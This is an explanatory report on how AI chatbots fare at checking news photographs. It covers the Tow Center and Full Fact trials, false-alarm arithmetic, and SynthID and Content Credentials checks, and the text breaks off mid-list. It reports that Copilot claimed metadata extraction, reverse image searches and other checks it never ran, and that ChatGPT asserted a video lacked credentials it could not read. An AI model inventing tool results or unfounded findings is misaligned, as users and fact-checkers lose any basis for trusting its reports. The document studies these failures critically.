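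Grok's Deep Research mode picked up many of the same clues, but someone in the picture was wearing a "Venice Beach" shirt. A human fact-checker would know that people wear shirts from places they aren't in, but Grok took the text literally and narrowed the search to Venice Beach in California or Venice in Italy. Because the other clues pointed to Europe, it concluded that the photograph showed floods in Venice.

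Mistakes like this one compound because each step builds on the one before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gets the place right 60% of the time, the date right in half of those cases, and the photographer right in a fifth of the cases where both place and date are right. It would get all three right 6% of the time (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2), even though it usually gets the place right.

Most of the models showed this pattern with a picture of Pope Leo XIV taken in May 2025. They recognised the Vatican but mistook Leo for one of his predecessors, usually Francis, so they gave the wrong date and photographer. They probably made this mistake because the web has far more pictures of the earlier popes.

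### Two kitchens

The clearest failure involves a photograph Sergey Ponomarev took for the New York Times of a wrecked house in Azgour, Morocco, after the September 2023 earthquake. The Deep Research version of o4-mini-high placed it in the early weeks of Russia's full-scale war on Ukraine. An Associated Press photograph from that period shows a kitchen in Kharkiv damaged by shelling, and "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" accurately describes both pictures.

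This is a serious weakness when checking recycled images, which Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, counts among the dominant forms of misinformation. If somebody posts the Moroccan photograph and claims it shows Kharkiv, a reverse image search could expose the false caption by finding coverage of the earthquake. A chatbot that searches for collapsed kitchen ceilings may find the Kharkiv picture, along with many true reports about shelling, and confirm the caption.

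If somebody posted the same photograph with a correct caption, as earthquake damage in Morocco, the same search could lead the chatbot to say they had recycled a picture from Ukraine. Grok made a similar mistake with the photograph of Mariam Dawwas in Gaza, which it said was from Yemen. The search can therefore lead a chatbot to support a false caption or reject a true one, and the user can't tell from the answer which has happened.

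Some newer research systems separate text search from reverse image search. *EviScene* (2026) describes an agent for checking the facts behind an image. The agent's instructions state that a text search "does not upload the current image", and tell it to use a separate reverse image search to find the picture itself. They also tell it not to treat any result as proof merely because the title, subject or scene looks similar. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) likewise provides its model with results from both a text search and Google Lens, and labels the Lens results only as pages that carried a similar picture.

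The caution is necessary because reverse image search also returns lookalikes. A sighted person can usually tell the two kitchens apart by comparing the photographs. A blind person who asks for a description of each may hear about a partially collapsed kitchen ceiling twice and reasonably conclude that they are the same photograph. Follow-up questions about details, such as which wall has the window, might distinguish them, but the answers come from the same sort of model that failed to distinguish the pictures earlier. The date and photo credit on the page are probably better evidence for a blind user, provided the page contains the picture.

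Professional fact-checkers also have tools that chatbots don't necessarily use. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes one that compares each image on a web page with a database of fakes that fact-checkers have already debunked. A match gives the user a quick warning, but an image without a match may still be fake, because new fakes aren't in the database yet.

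Working from a description can help when a picture has never appeared online, because reverse image search has nothing to find and visual clues may be the only evidence. Most of the models read blurred signs in a photograph of a protest in Los Angeles, which helped them identify the exact spot. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* summarises a June 2025 trial of 500 tests, in which o4-mini-high beat every other model and Google Lens at working out where photographs were taken.

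The same o4-mini-high did worst of the seven when the Tow Center asked whether photographs were real. Recognising the architecture of a street is evidently a different skill from judging whether a photograph of it is real. Foeke Postma, who ran the Bellingcat trial, told Columbia Journalism Review that he uses chatbots to help interpret details he might not catch himself. This is sensible for an investigator who will then check the details, but most people who ask a chatbot about a picture want the chatbot to check it for them.

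### Real pictures, false alarms

All seven models called at least one of the ten real photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six.

The models often justified calling a real photograph AI-generated by stating, wrongly, that no news organisation had published it. GPT-5 called a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza AI-generated, writing that "a thorough reverse search did not find this exact image in reputable news outlets". It added that such a striking scene would probably have appeared in the press if it were real.

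GPT-5's argument isn't silly. A missing match can be good evidence against a supposed agency photograph, but only if the search would have found a match had there been one. Let s be the chance that the search finds a real, published photograph, and assume that it never finds a match for a fake. Then finding no match multiplies the odds that the picture is fake by

1 / (1 − s).

When a search that can find 95% of published photographs doesn't find an image, the odds that the image was never published rise by a factor of 20, which is strong evidence, but if the search can find only 10%, they rise by a factor of 1.1, which is almost none. The chatbots' text searches were probably much closer to 10%, yet GPT-5 drew a conclusion that only a good search would have supported.

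Verdicts also changed with the form of the file. A model sometimes called a downloaded photograph AI-generated and a screenshot of the same photograph real, and sometimes did the reverse.

A screenshot changes the pixels slightly through resizing and compression, which may be enough to alter a chatbot's verdict. Xu and colleagues found that saving a photo in a different format shifted an image encoder's score. But chatbots can also give different answers to an identical file. Columbia Journalism Review doesn't report how often that happened, so it's unclear how much the screenshots mattered. Either way, getting "AI-generated" for one copy and "real" for another leaves the question open, but most people ask only once and wouldn't see the conflict.

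Even when the models correctly called a photograph real, they often hedged with words such as "likely" or "appears to be". Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska list this as a weakness, which seems a little harsh, because a model that has failed to find the original shouldn't be certain. The bigger problem is that the hedging didn't track accuracy, since the models hedged some correct answers and gave some wrong ones with complete confidence. Turning on the slower research modes made the models less likely to decline or express uncertainty, but not necessarily more accurate.

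The test used only ten photographs, so six false alarms are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88% (95% confidence interval). If the researchers asked about each photograph several times, a single wrong answer may have been enough to count it among the six, and the rate per answer would then be lower. Agency photographs of wars and disasters are also more dramatic and better composed than ordinary snapshots, which may make a model more likely to call them AI-generated.

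And since the test contained no fakes, it can't show whether the models that raised the fewest false alarms were any good at detection.

### Copilot's imaginary investigation

Copilot produced entire provenance reports with invented tools, coordinates and sources. When Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska gave it a screenshot of a photograph taken during an earthquake in Myanmar, it claimed to have:

- extracted the camera's metadata, although the screenshot contained none
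- run reverse image searches on Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex
- used Bellingcat's Shadow Finder, a tool that works out possible locations from the length of a shadow
- searched the public records of the US Copyright Office

It concluded that these checks confirmed that one John Smith had taken the picture on 23 June 2025 at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

A language model can report a reverse image search that never took place because the report is just text the model generates. Running a search requires the software around the model to send a request and return the result, and nothing automatically stops the model from writing the report even if no search was run.

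This is arguably worse than a wrong verdict with no reasons. The invented checks are the ones a careful person would want, so the report may sound more convincing to users who know more about verification. The digital literacy researcher Mike Caulfield told Columbia Journalism Review, "You don't know when it's just making stuff up."

Users can check some of these claims. A genuine match has a web address, so the user can open the page and see whether the photograph is there, or have a screen reader read the credit and date. A claim to have read camera metadata from a screenshot is immediately suspect. Claims about shadow angles are much harder for an ordinary user to test.

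Developers can also write rules against this behaviour. *EviScene* instructs its agent not to treat a search result as a source it has inspected, and not to overstate a tool's output. The need for such rules suggests that models make these mistakes easily, and they may still make them when instructed not to.

Five months after the Tow Center published its results, Microsoft's *Search by image with AI* (2026) promoted Copilot's image search for "fact-checking photos", among other uses. It presents the feature as an advance on traditional reverse image search, which matches a picture to similar ones online, but that matching is what a user needs to check a news photograph. Copilot may have improved by then, though a promotional page isn't evidence that it had.

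Chatbots can also invent visual evidence. TechRadar's *‘I don't understand how this happens’* relays a Reddit user's account of asking Gemini about a broken dryer. Gemini reported a break in the heating element. The user couldn't see one and asked for an arrow pointing to it. Gemini returned a version of the photo with the arrow and a newly broken coil. This is a single anecdote about a household appliance, and it may have happened because Gemini regenerates the whole picture when asked to annotate it. Still, someone who asks a chatbot to circle the signs of AI in a photograph could run into the same problem.

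### What newer models change

Newer models have replaced all seven that the Tow Center tested, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the new ones. Models come out so quickly that Bellingcat reran its geolocation trial after only two months, adding GPT-5, Grok 4 and Google's AI Mode.

Yu and colleagues measured encouragingly low false-alarm rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but they gave the models only the picture, so the models could not make GPT-5's mistake of treating a poor search as proof that a photograph had never appeared in the press. They also did not ask the models where or when a photograph was taken.

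Chatbots have apparently become quite good at a related task, answering written questions about foreign propaganda. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had pushed since December 2025. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", according to the headline. But text search is the right tool for written questions, so a chatbot could answer all 30 correctly and still confuse the two kitchens.

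### When "AI-generated" is probably wrong

A chatbot that raises more false alarms than the best current models can be wrong about many of the pictures it calls fake. In a hypothetical example, such a chatbot checks 100 images, of which 20 are synthetic and 80 are real photographs. It catches 60% of the synthetic images and wrongly flags 10% of the real ones.

| | Called "AI-generated" | Called "real" | Total |
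|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Real | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

An "AI-generated" verdict is right in 12 of 20 cases, or 60%, and a "real" verdict is right in 72 of 80, or 90%. Because 80% of all the pictures are real, a "real" verdict raises the chance that a picture is real by only ten points. An "AI-generated" verdict raises the chance that a picture is fake by 40 points, from 20% to 60%, but two in five of the pictures given that verdict are still real.

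With f, c and a as before (the share of fakes, the share of them caught and the false-alarm rate), the proportion of "AI-generated" verdicts that are right is

fc / [fc + (1 − f)a].

At the assumed rates, if fewer than one picture in seven is synthetic, less than half of the pictures the chatbot flags as AI-generated actually are. If only 5 in 100 are synthetic, the chatbot flags three of them along with nine or ten real photographs, so about three quarters of its flags are wrong.

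Reducing false alarms can improve the accuracy of "AI-generated" verdicts more than catching extra fakes. In the original example, catching 90% of fakes instead of 60% makes 69% of those verdicts right. Halving the false-alarm rate to 5% while still catching 60% of fakes makes 75% of them right.

The five commercial detectors that NewsGuard tried on real pictures from the US-Iran war had a pooled false-alarm rate of 13.3%, so the 10% assumed in the example is not extreme. If the rate were instead the 1.6% that Yu and colleagues measured for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 90% of the "AI-generated" verdicts in the example would be right. If it were 60%, which is o4-mini-high's six out of ten taken at face value, 20% of the verdicts would be right. Because 20% of the original 100 images were fake, an "AI-generated" verdict would then give no information about whether an image was fake.

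## Full Fact's record of wrong answers in 2026

In February 2026, reporters at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing chatbots on claims they were about to debunk. For each claim, a reporter drafted a neutral question that a reader might ask and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). They asked again once the fact check was online. In the first five months they logged 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

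Full Fact's trial was closer to everyday use than NewsGuard's or the Tow Center's because it asked about whatever was circulating at the time. NewsGuard made its own fakes, and the Tow Center picked well-known press photographs. Full Fact's was also the only one of the three tests to record how answers changed once a fact check existed.

### Errors without a total

Full Fact didn't publish the number of correct answers, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the trial. Its 39 errors aren't single answers either, because one entry can cover several chatbots that got the same claim wrong. Counting every model named in the 33 entries from before publication gives 60 wrong answers:

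| Kind of claim | Entries | Grok | ChatGPT | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic picture or video | 13 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Edited picture | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recycled or miscaptioned | 12 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Real footage called AI-generated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Text or document | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 23 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 7 |

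(The sorting is approximate. Full Fact's list calls four of the 13 synthetic pictures only "fake", though its separate fact checks attribute two of those to AI. One of the six text errors may have come from a fake council poster.)

If each of the five models was asked each question once, they gave 165 answers about these 33 claims, of which 36% were wrong. The true rate of major errors must be lower, because this figure leaves out every claim that all five models got right. The rate would be 12% if Full Fact asked about 100 claims in total, and 4% if it asked about 300.

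The counts are more useful for comparing the chatbots with each other, provided they all got the same questions. On 22 claims, only one of Grok and ChatGPT was wrong, and in 18 of these it was Grok. If the two were equally reliable, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 230 trials. But a chatbot that often declined to answer would also have few errors, and Full Fact doesn't report refusals.

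The claims also aren't typical of what people ask about. Full Fact chose them because they looked worth debunking, so probably few of them involved honestly presented photographs. The single false alarm in the table is therefore no guide to how common false alarms are.

### Fakes that fitted the news

Several of the synthetic pictures illustrated real events. On 10 July 2026, a cabin window broke on a Ryanair flight from Greece to Germany, and a passenger was nearly sucked out. A synthetic picture then circulated of a Ryanair cabin with the whole window frame destroyed and broken glass over the seats. Genuine photographs of the damage show neither. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all told Full Fact that the picture was real. A web search would have found many accurate reports of the accident, which may have made the picture seem plausible.

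According to Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane after passenger was nearly sucked out*, the picture carried a SynthID watermark from OpenAI's tools. ChatGPT had therefore described a picture made with its own company's software as genuine, much as Gemini did with the torch march in Kashmir.

Four of the five models accepted as real a picture of Earth supposedly taken through a window of the Orion spacecraft during Artemis II, NASA's crewed flight around the Moon. The entry does not list Gemini 3.1 Pro. Full Fact's *Fake image of Earth from Artemis II mission shared online* points out that the window in the picture has five sides, while those on the real capsule have four. Anyone who compared the picture with a NASA photograph could see the difference, but a description such as "Earth through a spacecraft window" would fit both.

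Gemini 3.1 Pro did accept another Artemis fake as real, as did ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The picture showed a huge lunar crater, the Orientale Basin, with Earth behind it. Full Fact's *‘Photo from Artemis II’ of moon crater with Earth in background* (2026) traced it to a Facebook page whose version still had Gemini's diamond logo. The page had also said in a comment that a very similar picture was "just updated using AI". This evidence was public, but finding it meant tracing the picture to an earlier post.

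### An edit, an old fire and a false alarm

The one edited picture shows Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, running near his home with a film crew around him. People shared it as proof that he was running for the cameras. Full Fact's *Image of Andy Burnham running has been edited to include film crew* compares it with the genuine photograph that the news agency PA Media took on 25 July, which has no crew in it.

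The edit also turned a black car facing the police car into a reddish one facing away, changed the police car's number plate, and added a microphone pole coming out of a hedge and feet without bodies. Grok called the picture genuine, and the entry doesn't mention the other models. This edit was probably easier to catch than the one to the Chinese shopfront in the test by Yu and colleagues, where somebody had only removed two vehicles and left nothing strange behind.

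Chatbots can accept a false caption on recycled footage or reject it for a false reason, and they made both mistakes with a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station. On 8 March, a Turkish-language account on X posted the video as firefighting in Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Grok and ChatGPT placed the fire in Tel Aviv. ChatGPT named a street and claimed that an Israeli news outlet had first posted the footage on 26 October 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro also dated the video to October 2024, although the fire happened on the day of the post.

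ChatGPT described a video game clip of a fighter jet being shot down as Israel's missile defences at work, and a scene from an Egyptian television series as a real Israeli soldier knocked down by an artillery blast. Somebody posted footage from the September 2025 Unite the Kingdom march and claimed it showed the May 2026 march of the same name, and every model except Grok accepted the later date. This case was harder because the people and banners presumably fitted either march, so only an earlier copy of the video could show the true date.

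The false alarm also involved recycled footage. Posts on 8 June claimed that a video of a large fire showed an Iranian attack on energy infrastructure in Tel Aviv. Full Fact's *Video shows 2020 market fire in UAE, not a recent Iranian attack* matched it to a Facebook post from August 2020 and to a street in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly labelled the footage as AI-generated. Users who believed it would have been right to distrust the caption, but would also have thought the fire never happened.

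### What changed after publication

Many answers improved once a fact check was online. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture then rejected it. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash had both mistaken a Green Party candidate's campaign video in Bengali for an election victory celebration, and they corrected themselves. Grok had also accepted an AI-generated picture that supposedly showed a Jewish charity's ambulances burning in a real arson attack in London, but later debunked it by citing Full Fact's article.

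The corrected answers often cited Full Fact's articles, which suggests that the verdicts came from web search. The models could hardly have learned them in training. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), a report on a competition for automated fact-checking systems, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's training cutoff as January 2025, 18 months before the Ryanair accident. That model's answer about the picture changed within days, almost certainly not because the model had become better at inspecting pictures.

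Some of the other changes may have been due to chance. Full Fact has since started asking five chatbots the same 22 questions every day, and its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the results of the first ten weeks. One question was when England last won a major football trophy. Several chatbots correctly answered 2025 on some days and wrongly answered 2022 on others, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* ("Five AI chatbots put to an accuracy test").

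This affects any before-and-after comparison. A chatbot that answered at random and was wrong half the time would appear to correct half of its errors on the second attempt, even if nobody had published a new article. An answer that cites the new article is therefore much stronger evidence of the article's effect than one that only changed.

Full Fact lists six errors from after publication:

- Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still accepted the Artemis II picture of Earth.
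- Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the Ajman fire AI-generated.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave the wrong date for the Unite the Kingdom march.
- Grok still accepted an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest.
- Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.
- Grok dropped a false quotation from New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but now claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

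Five of these are old errors and one is new. Full Fact doesn't report the second answer for every claim, so the chatbots may not have corrected the other 28 of the original 33.

The Ajman fire is the most revealing of the six, because fact checks of that video existed before Full Fact first asked about it. In March, posts had claimed that it showed Dubai's airport on fire. Alphonso (2026), in *Old UAE Fire Video Falsely Linked to Dubai Airport Drone Attack*, debunked that claim for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM on 17 March, 12 weeks before the Tel Aviv version appeared. Full Fact had checked the Dubai claim too. A search worded around Tel Aviv might easily have missed these articles about Dubai airport, but a reverse image search would have had a better chance of finding them.

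A larger study of written claims also found that chatbots don't reliably use fact checks that are already online. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on about 6,000 claims that the US fact-checker PolitiFact had already rated on a six-point scale. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with each of the six ratings weighted equally. Without search or other help, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3.

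Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but two Gemini 2.0 models did worse with search than without it. The search version of GPT-4o linked to the matching PolitiFact article in only 46% of answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave any web address in only 14 answers. These models are much older than those in use now, so the exact figures probably no longer hold, but Full Fact found the same unevenness in 2026.

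DeVerna and colleagues also gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, and standard GPT-4o then scored 0.90. The summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, and for 98% of claims the matching summary was among the first six supplied. So the models mostly had to recognise the right summary and copy its rating, which is much easier than judging the claim.

### A picture nobody has checked

If a chatbot's correct verdict came from a published fact check, it says little about how the chatbot would handle a new picture. Suppose a fraction p of the pictures people ask about have a fact check that the chatbot can find. Let r₁ be its accuracy on those pictures and r₀ its accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

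p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₀.

If r₁ were 90% and r₀ were 50% (invented values), a chatbot would be right 90% of the time in a test made up entirely of well-known debunked fakes (p = 1), but only 54% of the time if one picture in ten had a fact check (p = 0.1). Tests that draw on fact-checkers' archives can therefore overstate the accuracy of any chatbot with web search, unless the testers block access to the fact checks. The AVerImaTeC competition tries to do this by allowing only evidence published before the claim.

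Full Fact's first round of questions did something similar under live conditions, since its own article didn't exist yet. Its results may still overstate how well the chatbots handle new pictures, because other outlets could have covered the claim by the time a reporter was finishing an article. Someone who sees a picture within an hour of its first appearance has less coverage to find. DFRLab found the same effect in Grok's answers about the fake airport video in June 2025, which improved only after X users had written a correction.

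Most pictures will never get a fact check, because fact-checkers concentrate on claims that spread widely. If a fake circulates only in one town's Facebook group or a family chat, there may never be a published fact check for a chatbot to find. A chatbot could still find the original of a recycled photograph, or a genuine photograph of the same event that contradicts a fake, as Full Fact's reporters did with the Ryanair cabin. But that requires comparing pictures, and many of the chatbots' answers seem to have relied on comparisons other people had already made.

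### Links instead of pictures

OpenAI told Full Fact that it took the examples seriously, but objected that some prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the image or video files. This is the companies' strongest objection, because a model that can't open a link can't examine the image or video.

Some of the errors suggest that the model never received the image. Full Fact asked about an AI-generated picture of a rally in Wigan against the political party Reform UK. Grok called it real, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT as "the East Lancs car boot sale". The last two answers seem unlikely from a model that had received the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro also mistook a traffic jam in Armenia for the Burning Man festival in Nevada. X posts often can't be read without logging in, and a model that receives only a post's address may guess from the text around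 it.

So the trial is weak evidence about how well these models judge pictures, but that doesn't excuse the answers. Many people would paste a link, and a chatbot that can't open it should tell them so. Inventing a car boot sale is the same kind of failure as Copilot reporting searches it never ran.

The objection also doesn't account for chatbots' errors about fakes in general, because NewsGuard uploaded its Sora videos as files and ChatGPT still usually failed to recognize the ones without a logo as fake.

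### Testing through the API

OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used the companies' application programming interfaces (APIs), through which developers' software sends requests to a model, rather than the apps that most people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) says researchers often use APIs because testing through the chat interface is difficult and costly, and an API gives them more control. But it acknowledges that an API isn't what chatbot users encounter. An app can add hidden instructions, web search and other tools, and Full Fact doesn't list which tools its API requests could use.

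The companies are right that results can differ between the API and the apps, but the apps don't necessarily do better. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems by sending identical prompts through both between March and May 2026, which overlaps with Full Fact's trial. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API, and repeated answers agreed slightly more often, 96.9% of the time against 94.8% in the apps.

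The gap varied widely between tests. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points higher through the API on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, while GPT 5.3 Instant scored 2.4 points higher in the app on a test of social bias. Adding publicly circulated versions of the apps' hidden instructions to the API requests didn't close the gap in accuracy. Wang and colleagues also couldn't confirm that the app and the API used the same version of each model.

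The study used written questions and turned web search off, or asked Gemini not to use it, so it can't show whether the apps are better at checking news pictures, where search and watermark detectors could help a lot. It does undermine the assumption that testing through an API makes a chatbot look worse than it is.

Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that the public version of Grok told X users that the Glasgow video showed Tel Aviv, the same error it made in the trial. Grok also repeatedly told another user that a genuine photograph of the Glasgow fire was AI-generated. X did not respond to Full Fact's request for comment on the trial.

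### Google's retest

Google also objected that the Gemini models were out of date. That is fair for 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, which belonged to an earlier generation and gave 21 of Gemini's 28 wrong answers before publication. But 3.1 Pro gave the other seven, including the false alarm about the Ajman fire, and Full Fact describes Gemini 3 as Google's most recent generation at the time. 3.1 Pro also repeated two of its errors after publication. Excluding the older models would remove only three of the 33 entries, because Grok, ChatGPT or Gemini 3.1 Pro was also wrong in each of the others.

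A Google spokesperson added that the claims "were consistently debunked" when the company retested them on the Gemini website. Full Fact does not report how many times Google asked each question, how it worded the questions, or whether it uploaded the pictures.

The timing is a bigger problem, because Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when the fact checks were already online. Even if every answer was correct, the retest matches the second round of questions, asked after publication, and can't show how the Gemini website would have answered when the picture was new. The result is still mildly encouraging, because 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro all made errors that persisted after publication, and the website apparently didn't repeat them.

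To find out how the apps handle new pictures, testers would need to upload each one within hours of its first appearance and save the answers before anyone publishes a fact check. They would also need to include genuine news photographs from the same day and publish every answer, right or wrong. Full Fact's daily benchmark assesses correct answers as well as errors, but its first 22 questions are all text.

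## Watermark and metadata checks in Gemini and ChatGPT

Watermarks and signed metadata can identify an AI-generated picture before anyone has fact-checked it, so they could help in the first hours after it appears. The Gemini app has checked pictures for Google's watermark on request since November 2025. ChatGPT apparently doesn't check for OpenAI's, so users have to upload the picture to a separate page.

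### How the two signals work

Content Credentials can list which tools made or changed a file, and when. The camera or program that writes this record computes a short fingerprint of the record and the picture, then signs it with a secret key. Checking software tests the signature with a matching public key. If someone edits the picture in a program that doesn't update the record, the fingerprint no longer matches and the check returns an error.

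According to OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance*, its checking service reports Content Credentials as "detected" only if they are valid, OpenAI issued them and they list an AI-generation step. A picture with valid credentials from another company's image generator comes back as "not detected", although a separate field can still name that company. An app that showed only the main result would leave out that name, which is the more useful information.

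SynthID's watermark consists of small changes that the generator makes to an image's pixels. It carries much less information than a metadata record, but copying the pixels copies the watermark too.

The two signals therefore survive different things, according to OpenAI's help page on provenance and Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the help page for the Gemini check:

| What happens to the picture | Content Credentials | SynthID |
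|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Lost | Usually survives |
| Conversion to another format | Often lost | Usually survives, but may weaken |
| Light crop | Lost or invalid, unless the editing program updates them | Usually survives |
| Heavy crop or compression | Lost or invalid, unless the editing program updates them | May be undetectable |
| Upload to a social network | Lost if the network strips metadata | Usually survives |

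These are mostly the companies' own claims, and neither help page gives a detection rate for images. There is some independent evidence that the watermark can survive sharing on social media. A fake picture of US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely in 2026, and the fact-checking site Snopes still found a SynthID watermark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). One case doesn't show how often the watermark survives, because a fake that had lost its watermark would not lead to a story like this.

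### From ChatGPT to a social network and back

Suppose somebody uses ChatGPT in September 2026 to make a picture of a flooded railway station.

1. ChatGPT produces a file with both signals. The maker may lose the Content Credentials just by saving the file the wrong way. A journalist at The Decoder found that the download button for Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept a video's credentials, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" dropped them.
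2. The maker posts the picture on a social network, which strips the metadata and compresses the file. The record of which tool made the picture, and when, is now gone. The watermark probably remains.
3. A reader takes a screenshot and crops it to the picture. This removes the caption, the account name and any "AI" label that the network displayed beside the picture. The watermark probably still remains.
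4. The reader uploads the screenshot to an assistant. ChatGPT's model receives the pixels, but OpenAI documents no step in which ChatGPT runs a watermark detector on them. Gemini does look for SynthID, but Google's help page warns that it recognises only content made with Google's own tools.

So both apps could miss a watermark that is still in the image when it reaches the reader. OpenAI's checking page could probably find it, as could the website that Google opened to the public in October 2026, but the reader has to know about these tools to use them.

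### What Google and OpenAI have launched

Google introduced its SynthID watermark in 2023, but for two years the public had few ways to check for it. In *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced the first check built into the chatbot. The user uploads an image and asks something like "Is this AI-generated?" Google later extended the check to video and audio.

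In May 2026, *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (Richardson and Kohli, 2026) announced that the check was expanding to Google Search. The same day, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that the company was adding SynthID to its images, which had carried Content Credentials since 2024.

| Date | Change |
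|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | Gemini app starts checking images for SynthID |
| 19 May 2026 | Google adds the check to Search (Lens, AI Mode and Circle to Search) and promises it for Chrome "over the coming weeks" |
| 19 May 2026 | Gemini app starts reading Content Credentials, with Search and Chrome to follow |
| 19 May 2026 | OpenAI adds SynthID to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API, and previews the Verify page |
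| 31 July 2026 | OpenAI adds audio to Verify and opens a provenance API for developers |
| 7 October 2026 | Google opens its standalone SynthID Detector to the public |

These dates help explain why AI Mode wrongly called the picture of Elizaldy Co authentic in October 2025. Google did not announce the SynthID check for AI Mode until seven months later. The watermark may well have been intact in the copies that people uploaded.

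They also lend some support to Google's complaint that Full Fact tested Gemini through the API. Google describes the check as a feature of the Gemini app for signed-in users, so API requests probably didn't trigger it. That could have affected Gemini's answers about fakes made with Google's tools, such as the picture of the lunar crater, but not about the recycled videos.

The October website is the broadest of these tools. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced that the site would also identify content made with partners' tools. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google Opens SynthID Detector To All*, it covers Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, and will later cover Apple. The checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome handle more than a million requests a day.

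The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that the makers of many other image generators have little incentive to join. People who want to deceive can choose a generator that adds no watermark.

### Does ChatGPT check an uploaded picture?

ChatGPT apparently doesn't check images for watermarks or provenance metadata itself. OpenAI doesn't explicitly rule it out, but its help page directs people who want to check a picture to OpenAI's Verify page and developers to the provenance API, and mentions no check inside ChatGPT. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026), a July 2026 article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, also describes OpenAI's detector as a standalone website and not part of the chatbot.

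In *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*, a user on OpenAI's community forum reports more direct evidence. They describe uploading an OpenAI-made picture to ChatGPT, where the file seemed to contain only a header, the pixel data and an end marker. The Verify page found both Content Credentials and SynthID in the original.

If this single unconfirmed report is right, ChatGPT couldn't have read the Content Credentials in that chat, however the user worded the question. But the SynthID watermark is in the pixel data, so OpenAI could still add a watermark check without changing how ChatGPT handles uploads.

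The Decoder found a related problem in January 2026, before the Verify page existed. In a quick test for its article *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, the journalist made a video with Sora and confirmed with the official Content Credentials checker that OpenAI had issued credentials for it. ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.2, confidently claimed that the video had none.

The trial covered one video, but the answer is worrying because ChatGPT reported finding no credentials when it apparently couldn't check for them. A user who knows that OpenAI labels its videos could take that answer as evidence that the clip came from a camera. "I can't read Content Credentials" would have been accurate and consistent with OpenAI's statement to NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated.

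In its developer guide, Anthropic similarly advises against relying on Claude to detect fakes. It currently writes that Claude "cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated" and might be wrong if asked. In an older version, from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic gave the same advice but wrote that Claude "does not know" whether an image is AI-generated.

Taken literally, "cannot determine" is too strong, because Claude Fable 5 was good at catching fake portraits. But it also flagged real portraits as fake, so the advice is sound. However, the advice appears in a guide for developers, which few people who ask Claude about a viral picture will have read.

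Claude doesn't make images, so Anthropic has no image watermark of its own to look for. Anthropic could still add a separate check for other companies' Content Credentials, because the standard is open.

### Errors between the detector and the answer

A different weakness of Gemini's check is that the user can't easily tell which part of an answer came from the detector. The detector examines the file, but a language model writes the answer, and Kohli and Richardson said at the launch that Gemini would also use "its own reasoning".

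In January 2026, the White House posted a photograph of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong apparently sobbing during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the US homeland security secretary had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. Reporters for The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) saved the crying version from X and asked Gemini to check it for SynthID. They got three different answers within a day:

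- SynthID indicated that Google's AI had probably made or modified all or part of the picture.
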